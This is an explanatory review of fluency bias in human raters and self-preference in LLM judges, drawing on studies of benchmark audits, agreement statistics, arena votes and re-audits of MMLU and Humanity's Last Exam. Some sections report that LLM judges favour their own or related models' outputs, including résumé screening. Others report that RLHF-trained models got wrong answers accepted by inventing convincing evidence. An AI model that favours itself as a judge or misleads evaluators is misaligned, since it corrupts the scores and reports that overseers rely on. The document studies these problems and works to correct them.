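# Fluency bias in human audits of benchmarks and self-preference in LLM judges

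## What are fluency bias and self-preference?

Fluency bias and self-preference are systematic errors in how people and AI systems judge written answers. A rater with fluency bias accepts more wrong answers when they are well written. A language model with self-preference rates its own answers above equally good ones from other models. Both matter because the published scores of AI systems depend on such judgements.

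Most of those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually with an answer key, that researchers use to compare models. Testing dozens of models on thousands of questions produces more answers than people can easily grade, so researchers often have another model do the grading. An LLM judge is a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) prompted to score, compare or accept texts. The prompt can be simple. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. Where they could, they gave the models the human raters' instructions, plus a line telling them to choose one of the permitted answers and not to explain.

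### The path of one benchmark question

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. One published question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages that such a question goes through, with a person or a model making a decision at each stage.

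| Stage | Who or what decides | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The contributor, an expert in the subject | What to ask, what the correct answer is, and how to explain it in a written rationale |
| Difficulty screen | GPT-4o, as LLM judge | Whether any of six language models has matched the contributor's answer; if one has, the question fails the screen |
| First review | One to three reviewers with graduate degrees | Whether the question is clear, closed-ended and within the guidelines |
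| Second review | The organisers, or experts they trained | Whether the question enters the benchmark |
| After release | Members of the public, student auditors, the organisers and the original author | Whether the question or its key contains a major error |
| Scoring | o3-mini, as LLM judge | Whether a tested model's final answer matches the key |

After that only arithmetic remains: a model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepted.

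The difficulty screen lets wrong keys through more easily than right ones because it takes the contributor's key as true. If the contributor has miscounted the tendons, a model that gives the right number counts as having failed, and the question looks hard. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts at the screen, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. Those reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. In such cases they had the contributor's explanation but no independent solution to compare it with, so good prose could lead them to accept a mistake. The organisers knew of this gap, and later offered rewards for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions from scratch.

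GPT-4o judged the answers in the screen, including its own, because it was also one of the six models used. The scoring judge, o3-mini, was also one of the tested models and scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. A judge has little room for favouritism when the answer key is a single number. The hummingbird question could be scored with a deterministic check, meaning a test run by code that always gives the same result on the same input, such as an exact match. Phan and colleagues used an LLM judge because correct answers can come in different forms, such as a fraction or a decimal. A judge comparing two essays without a key has far more room for favouritism.

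People often confuse human audits with grading. A human audit is a check by people of benchmark questions, answer keys or judges' verdicts, usually on a sample. Grading decides whether a particular model's answer is right. If an answer key is wrong, a grader who applies it accurately will mark every correct answer wrong, whichever model gave it. A biased grader can raise one model's score without changing another's, even when every key is correct. Fluency bias can affect both audits and grading, through the contributor's rationale in an audit and through the model's answer in grading. The safeguards also differ. Requiring auditors to solve the question themselves is one part of a structured audit, which is a human audit with fixed, separate questions, required evidence and controls on what the reviewer sees.

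### Fluency bias

Fluency bias is the part of a rater's verdict on correctness that changes with wording while correctness stays the same. For wrong answers it is a difference between two acceptance rates:

fluency bias = P(accept | wrong, well written) − P(accept | wrong, clumsy)

P(accept | …) is the share of such answers that raters accept as correct. Suppose raters read 100 well-written wrong answers and 100 poorly written wrong answers, and accept 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. The effect is 20 percentage points. The same subtraction works for correct answers, where the bias means that raters reject some answers because they are poorly written.

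A 20-point difference in how often reviewers accept wrong answers is enough to reorder a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and reviewers accept 90% of correct answers however they are worded. If reviewers also accept 40% of the wrong answers from the model that writes well, but only 20% from the model that writes clumsily, the first model scores 65% (45 correct answers plus 20 wrong ones) and the second scores 55% (45 plus 10).

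Holding correctness fixed matters because good writing and correct content often go together. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found fewer factual errors where the language was more complex in one set of model responses. If 80 of 100 well-written answers are correct and only 50 of 100 clumsy ones are, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will accept 80% and 50%, and none of that 30-point gap is bias. Two rates hold correctness fixed. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that a rater accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater rejects. The reviewers who accepted 40 well-written wrong answers and 20 clumsy ones have a true negative rate of 60% on well-written text and 80% on clumsy text. Overall accuracy would not show this difference.

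Varying the wording alone is not easy in practice, because polishing a clumsy answer can change what it claims. A reviewer who rejects a garbled sentence because it could mean two things is not showing bias, so a fair test needs two intelligible versions of the same claim.

A preference for good prose can be appropriate. Some evaluations include fluency as a criterion. The datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues collected include ratings of fluency and coherence, and Hosking and colleagues list fluency, meaning correct grammar and spelling, separately from factual accuracy. If the task is to say which of two correct explanations a beginner would follow more easily, the rater should judge the wording. The preference becomes a problem when the rater has to say whether an answer is true and the wording changes the verdict. A holistic judge gives one overall verdict, so nobody can tell how much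 of a high score reflects clarity and how much reflects accuracy. A single-axis judge, an LLM judge asked about only one quality, at least has a definite question to answer. Style bias is a related term for preferring one form of presentation over another when the content is the same, such as markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) over plain prose.

### Self-preference

An LLM judge can work pointwise, scoring or accepting one text alone, as o3-mini does in *Humanity's Last Exam*, or pairwise, choosing the better of two texts. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) prefer pairs for studying bias. They argue that seeing two texts together makes specific differences easier to notice, while absolute scores require a rater to apply the same abstract standard to every text. In pairwise judging, some judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt,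 so Wataoka and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also used the judge's probabilities instead of its vote. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the score for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others' outputs of equal quality. Its definition matches that of fluency bias, with authorship in place of wording. If a judge accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and 20% of another model's equally wrong answers, its self-preference on wrong answers is 20 percentage points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*: the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer compared with a similarly inferior one from another model.

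Frequent votes for its own answers are much weaker evidence that a judge is biased. A strong model compared with a weak one may write the better answer every time, so it could vote for itself every time and still be judging accurately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises the same objection to measuring bias by the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives other models' answers, because better answers produce such a gap without any bias.

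A study therefore needs an oracle label, a verdict it treats as correct. The label can come from an answer key, executed code, experts, or models outside the comparison. Roytburg and colleagues ran the code for programming tasks and checked for exact matches with the correct answers in mathematics. For open-ended tasks, they used the majority vote of three models unrelated to those under test. Wataoka and colleagues took their labels from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two models' responses.

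GPT-4 was the judge with the strongest bias in Wataoka and colleagues' study. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). People preferred the other model's response in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of them (42.5%). If "GPT-4's response is better" counts as the positive verdict, these percentages are the judge's true positive and true negative rates, and Wataoka and colleagues take the difference of 52 points as its self-preference. The raw votes barely show this bias, because GPT-4 voted for itself in 2,012 of all 2,238 pairs (90%) and people chose its response in 88%. The evidence of bias is almost entirely in the 278 pairs where people preferred the other model's response.

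Even so, the 52 points are probably not all favouritism. The pairs that a strong model loses may be harder to judge. To find out, one has to compare its votes for its own losing answers with its votes for other models' losing answers. The human label can also be a matter of taste. In one disputed pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave one. People preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's direct reply and GPT-4 voted for its own, though Wataoka and colleagues consider both high quality. They also note that a measure of this kind is not ideal if the labels are already biased.

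The same test works outside benchmarks. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines models that screen job applications and finds that most favour résumés they wrote over others of equivalent quality. Judges can also favour the outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer or those trained on the judge's outputs. This is called family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates it by never letting a judge score its own answers.

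### Why agreement is not accuracy

Oracle labels are expensive, so many projects instead report how often two raters agree. The raw percentage overstates the raters' reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, gives an example that can be adapted to benchmark audits. Suppose two reviewers each pass 95% of questions at random, without reading any. Both will pass the same question 90.25% of the time, and both will reject it 0.25% of the time. They will therefore agree on 90.5% of questions by chance, slightly more than in an audit that reported 90% agreement.

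Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction for this, compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so Pₒ is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so Pₑ is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33 / 0.48, about 0.69, which means the two disagree 31% as often as they would by chance.

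Kappa cannot detect an error that both raters make. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are correct, 20 are wrong but well written, and 20 are wrong and clumsy. Reviewer A accepts everything except the clumsy wrong answers. Reviewer B does the same apart from four slips, rejecting two correct answers and accepting two clumsy wrong ones. They agree on 96 answers. Each accepts 80, so Pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is 0.875, which a common rule of thumb labels "almost perfect". Yet both accepted all 20 of the well-written wrong answers. Reviewer C, who judges all 100 correctly, agrees with A on only 80, for a kappa of 0.55. A project that kept the two reviewers who agreed most would drop C, the only one without the bias.

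Artstein and Poesio write that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes some conditions that make this more likely. Biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can tight deadlines, which push raters towards superficial judgements. A group of similar experts may also amplify the biases its members share.

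The same problem affects comparisons between people and LLM judges. Bavaresco and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average kappa with human raters was 0.28 on tasks with categorical labels, but a higher figure would not necessarily mean a better judge. They warn that people and models may appear aligned only because similar biases affect both, and that the human raters may need checking too. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), on using models to classify texts for social research, treats high agreement as necessary but not sufficient, because readers also need to know which people or procedure set the reference standard and whether that standard captures what the study is meant to measure.

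## Do human raters reward fluent wording over correctness?

Wording affects people's judgements of correctness. People miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident, and they accept more wrong answers when a plausible argument comes with them. The evidence is weaker for fluency in the narrow sense of clean, readable prose. Measuring fluency bias directly would require changing only the wording of a wrong answer, and few experiments do this.

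### A confident tone hides errors

Hosking and colleagues first studied what people reward when they give a text an overall score. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by four language models available in 2023. One group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, exceeding what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format or length, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting information in the request, and self-contradiction. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

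Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each kind of error cost, with an equation of this form:

score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here eₖ is 1 if crowdworkers marked error k in a text and 0 otherwise, b is the expected score of a text with no marked errors, and wₖ is how much error k lowers the expected score. The fitting method, Lasso regression, reduces the weights of uninformative errors to zero, and six of the ten errors kept nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less, so a text could contain one and still score well.

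This result doesn't show that raters value grammar over factual accuracy. Bad grammar had no weight, probably because it was rare. Each of the errors without weight appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. The regression also counts only the factual errors that crowdworkers noticed.

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response next to one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters gave the misplaced response the lower score more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as having more factual errors and more contradictions. Neither should depend on the request. An accurate recipe is still accurate when someone has asked for a news summary, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression, which affects their answers to the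 specific questions. If so, raters may not judge accuracy independently even when asked about it separately.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a cautious, uncertain reply. A third asked for complex, technical language, and a fourth for short, simple words. This produced 1,500 texts, and another group of raters confirmed that the style had changed as intended. A new style could also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

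Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a style instruction, while the researchers marked fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers seem to have treated hesitation as a sign of error. Complex language did not significantly change their estimates of factual errors.

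Assertiveness is related to fluency but distinct from it. "The capital may be Canberra, though I am not certain" is fluent but hesitant, while "Capital is Sydney, this definite" is clumsy but assertive. The experiment is good evidence that tone affects judgments of correctness, but it provides no evidence that smoother grammar would do the same. It also relies on the researchers' own annotations, which they do not consider strictly unbiased.

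### Planted mistakes

Another way to compare wording with correctness is to plant language errors in some answers and factual errors in others. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct but contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Others were well written but false. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

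In the study, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The votes determined an Elo rating, a type of score used in chess, for each type of answer. Each type started at 1000 and gained points by winning comparisons.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
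|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, but half the length | 970 | 1029 |

A gap between two ratings implies an expected share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

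Crowdworkers would be expected to prefer the well-written answer with several major errors to the correct but ungrammatical one about 51% of the time, compared with about 22% for experts.

Crowdworkers and experts penalized bad grammar about equally. A correct, well-written answer would be expected to beat a correct, ungrammatical one 61% of the time among crowdworkers and 58% among experts. Experts penalized major factual errors much more than crowdworkers did. A correct answer would be expected to beat one with several major errors 83% of the time among experts, but only 59% among crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' main weakness was therefore that they overlooked false claims, not that they cared unusually strongly about grammar.

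Inattention may explain part of this. The crowdworkers' ratings all stayed fairly close to 1000, and their kappa with the experts was 0.08, barely better than chance. Even when asked to rate accuracy separately, they scored short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. When Wu and Aji asked about language alone, both crowdworkers and experts had trouble recognising spelling and grammar mistakes. None of the 12 answer types was both false and badly written, so the results cannot show how much good prose helps a wrong answer.

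Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found a sharper contrast in an earlier experiment on machine translation, reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy*. They showed 89 people five translations in sequence and asked after each one how much they trusted the system. For the fourth translation, one group saw a good translation, another saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning, and a third saw a fairly fluent one that gave the wrong meaning. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to lower trust more.

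The participants who lost trust may have had good reason. The clumsy translation was so hard to follow that half of those who had understood all the other translations got its comprehension question wrong. The study also included only one example of each kind of error, and trust recovered as soon as participants saw another good translation.

### Persuasive wrong answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's outputs, fit a reward model that predicts the ratings, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters give high ratings to wrong answers that sound right, even if only because they overlook the errors, the language model may learn to write more of them.

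Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct. They could see the story and the model's argument for its choice. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. To check these judgments, the researchers used labels from untimed human readers for the stories and a full set of tests for the programs.

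After RLHF, the models were hardly better at either task, but people accepted their outputs more often. To hold correctness fixed, Wen and colleagues looked at questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
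| Story questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on stories, and they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

This difference can't be attributed to fluency alone, because the answers differed in more than wording. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming result even contradicts a simple fluency explanation, because the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

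Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The reward model for the story questions was not given the story. The language model was given so little of it that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it had little to learn except how to sound persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the human study.

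Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does much less to weaken the finding about raters, who accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers once a model had learned, for whatever reason, to argue well for them.

The models in that study are now several generations old. A more recent experiment, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used explanations written by GPT-4o. Its 308 participants answered difficult two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers controlled whether Theta's answer was right, whether a one-paragraph explanation came with it, and whether it included links to sources. When there were no links, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. It also raised agreement with wrong answers, from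 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers was high to begin with because the questions were ones that most people get wrong.)

On average, participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers at 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for correct ones. However, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, for example by answering "yes" and then giving population figures that implied "no", and participants followed those less often.

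An explanation adds claims as well as words, so even the increase of less than five points on wrong answers is not purely an effect of wording. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) came closer to holding meaning fixed, although it used speech and asked about preference. Listeners compared a concise clip with a richer one of equivalent meaning and showed almost no preference for the richer clip, averaging 0.547, where 0.5 means no preference. Five LLM judges averaged 0.71.

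### Style in public votes

Wu and Aji planted mistakes that made their answers differ in grammar, but leading models no longer differ in this way. They still differ in length, formatting and tone, and most of the evidence about these differences comes from arenas, public websites where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer.

Arena researchers estimate the effect of style by adding it to the equation that ranks the models:

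P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each β is a model's strength. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on a feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. After this adjustment, a model's strength no longer includes the votes that the equation attributes to style.

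Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the method to Chatbot Arena in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). Emoji made almost no difference, but answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

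Formatting carries more weight in newer arenas. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports larger coefficients for lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) than for length (0.17). The longer answer won 72% of its 999 decisive votes, but this raw figure exaggerates length's influence on voters because the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers.

In the most detailed analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes on French answers in Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety (the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words). With the other features held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. In an otherwise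 even contest, these odds correspond to winning about 53% and 54% of the time. Such small advantages add up over many votes, and adjusting for these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

Readability made hardly any difference. Two of the three standard formulas that Zilinskas and colleagues tried had no significant association with votes, and the third had a small one that they do not consider meaningful by itself. The advantage of bold text shrank from 15.8% to 3.1% in conversations where the user had asked more than one question before voting. This could mean closer reading weakens the effect, but users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

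None of these votes has an oracle label, and voters say which answer they prefer rather than which is correct. A longer or better organised answer may also be more complete. In Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to scores on tests with known answers, as it should have if voters' taste for style were pure bias. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 before the adjustment and 0.703 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation with benchmark progress went from 0.73 to 0.72. Arena votes therefore show that people like certain styles, but not whether those styles help wrong answers beat correct ones. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that settling this would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

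### Does easy reading feel like truth?

Psychologists have run experiments of that kind, though on single sentences. Their explanation, called processing fluency, is that people take ease of processing as a sign that a statement is true.

The first evidence came from repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students rated these as more likely to be true in the later sessions. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but people may also treat it as evidence, since they often hear true things more than once. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, avoided this problem by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and changing only how easy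 the text colour was to read against the background. People called the more legible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the less legible ones about as often as chance would predict.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, found that people rated rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning, such as "Woes unite enemies". The effect weakened when the researchers told participants to separate a saying's poetic quality from its claim.

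These experiments make fluency bias plausible, but the participants had little besides their impressions to judge by, whereas a benchmark reviewer reads a longer text and can often check it. The studies of model outputs also fit the theory poorly. If ease of reading were the main cause, simple language should have made crowdworkers more trusting in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, readable answers should have won more votes in Compar:IA, and convoluted programs should have made Wen and colleagues' raters more suspicious.

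The effort of checking probably explains most of these results better. A rater sees at once whether an answer is confident, detailed and seemingly complete, but finding out whether it is true takes work. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed least on factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) and most on refusals (0.94), which are easy to recognise. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

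### Expertise, sources and time

Raters do better when they know more or can look things up, as expected if the effort of checking is the problem, but the improvement is limited.

Wu and Aji's experts penalised major factual errors far more than the crowdworkers did. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, so the experts probably did better because they took more care. Expertise helped Wen and colleagues' programmers less. They knew the language and could run the code, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

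In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources lowered participants' agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when the answers came without an explanation, even though only 28% of participants clicked on a link. Participants whose answers differed from Theta's often wrote that the sources had contradicted Theta. When a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, close to the 78.2% with neither.

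Raters may also fail to use evidence they are shown. Martindale and Carpuat showed participants a correct human translation after the misleading one. Average trust in the misleading translation did not fall (it went from 3.00 to 3.11), and nobody checked whether participants had noticed the difference in meaning. Wen and colleagues gave readers the whole story but only three minutes, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), far more than most people can read in that time. The people who wrote the answer key for the same questions had no time limit. Reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam*, with their five-minute rule, were closer to the hurried readers.

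## Do fluent errors survive human audits of benchmark data?

Many errors survive human audits of benchmark questions and answer keys, even when the auditors are experts. Researchers have not shown that fluent wording is the reason. Re-audits count the errors that earlier reviewers missed, but no published study appears to have tested whether those reviewers would have caught the same errors in clumsier prose.

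### What re-audits found

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which university students helped collect from online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each subject. They decided first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, then whether the answer key named that option. From this sample, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology the figure was 57%, and about a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer key. One faulty question presented sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

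Persuasive writing had little to do with many of these errors. Some chemistry questions had lost their last option because the extraction software had turned part of the question into option A. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that it did not include. The survival of these errors suggests that nobody had tried to answer the questions, since anyone who did would probably have noticed the problem.

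*Humanity's Last Exam* was checked more thoroughly, with two rounds of human review before release. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-audited all 2,500 questions, confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average after the re-audit, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the question text or answer key had been wrong. Besides wrong keys, the defects that *HLE-Verified* describes include ambiguous questions, unstated assumptions and rationales that contradict the final answer, so the 1,143 revisions are not a count of wrong keys.

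### Flags that ignore the wording

Checking thousands of questions again is expensive, so many re-audits first select the suspicious ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, do this using only a table of which models answered which questions correctly. They start from the Rasch model, a standard equation in educational testing:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

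θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so models that get one question right should also do better on the others. A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern. Strong models give the correct answer and lose the point, while some weak models happen to give the key's wrong answer and gain it. The question's results then correlate poorly or negatively with results on the rest of the benchmark.

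Truong and colleagues flagged the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and human reviewers, mostly specialists, checked them. The reviewers confirmed at most 42 of the 50 flags (84%) in any one benchmark. That percentage is not a benchmark's overall error rate, because the 50 questions were chosen as the most likely to be faulty.

The flags are calculated without using any reader's impression of the prose, so they could reveal errors that readers overlook. One of the nine benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. An earlier revision had labelled 88 of its 997 questions invalid, and the new flags led an expert to 16 more. The earlier reviewers did not necessarily read those 16 questions and miss the errors. Their revision also used models' answers to choose which questions to examine, so they may never have seen those 16. Truong and colleagues also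 count grading faults, which the earlier revision did not look for. In one case, the scoring software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question and key were fine.

They also tried a language model as first reviewer. OpenAI's o1 examined the first 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and sample answers, and identified invalid questions with 98% precision, meaning that almost all of its flags were right. Human reviewers found about 30 invalid questions, of which roughly 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The 98% is therefore good evidence that o1 can spot grading faults, but very little evidence about whether it can spot wrong keys.

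Flags based on models' answers also cannot detect a defect in a question that every model answers "correctly", as *Jais 3* (2026) notes about its audit of Arabic benchmarks. If a well-written mistake misleads the strong models too, their answers will match the key and the question won't be flagged. An auditor has to check some unflagged questions to find out how much the flags miss. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses a more flexible relative of the Rasch model, reports that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

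Simpler flags do worse. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Verification confirmed an error in only 23.8% of the flagged questions it covered. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, describe a similar test on pharmacology questions. Flagging questions where two models agreed against the key caught only 35.3% of the defective ones.

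### An AI auditor for 168 benchmarks

The largest re-audit so far used an AI agent in place of human readers. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the files for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including the instructions and the tests or answers used for scoring. The agent reported at least one major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

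People then reviewed 56 of the major findings, from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%, so some of the 25.7% are false alarms. The agent also misses some issues. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently proposed fixes for 21 issues, and the agent fully identified 14 of them when it could also read records of models attempting the tasks. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be lower or higher than 25.7%.

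Wang and colleagues suggest that these defects arise because experts take context for granted, a cause unrelated to style. In one of their examples, the task is to sort some records, but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that isn't in the instructions. A reviewer from the same discipline might make the same assumption as the task's author and miss the gap, however the task is worded.

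### Badly written questions survive too

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found many badly written questions in finished benchmarks. There should be few if human checks removed clumsy writing and let smooth errors through. They had an LLM judge check up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 rules, one rule at a time. The rules come from a rubric that educators use for multiple-choice exams and cover flaws such as unclear language, grammar that gives away the answer, implausible wrong options and more than one right answer.

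In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of questions broke at least two rules, enough to make a question unacceptable under the rubric. The rate was lower for questions from student exams, at 25% for the SAT benchmark and 64% for MMLU. These percentages are estimates from an LLM judge. The best judge of writing flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 82% of decisions, while a judge that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed on 74%.

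Writing flaws are associated with lower scores. In tests by Balepur and colleagues, ten models averaged 75% on benchmark questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved no model by more than one place. Moore and Diana (Moore also worked on *BenchMarker*) point out that the remaining questions may differ in content and difficulty, which random removal does not control for. Bad writing may therefore not have caused the whole difference.

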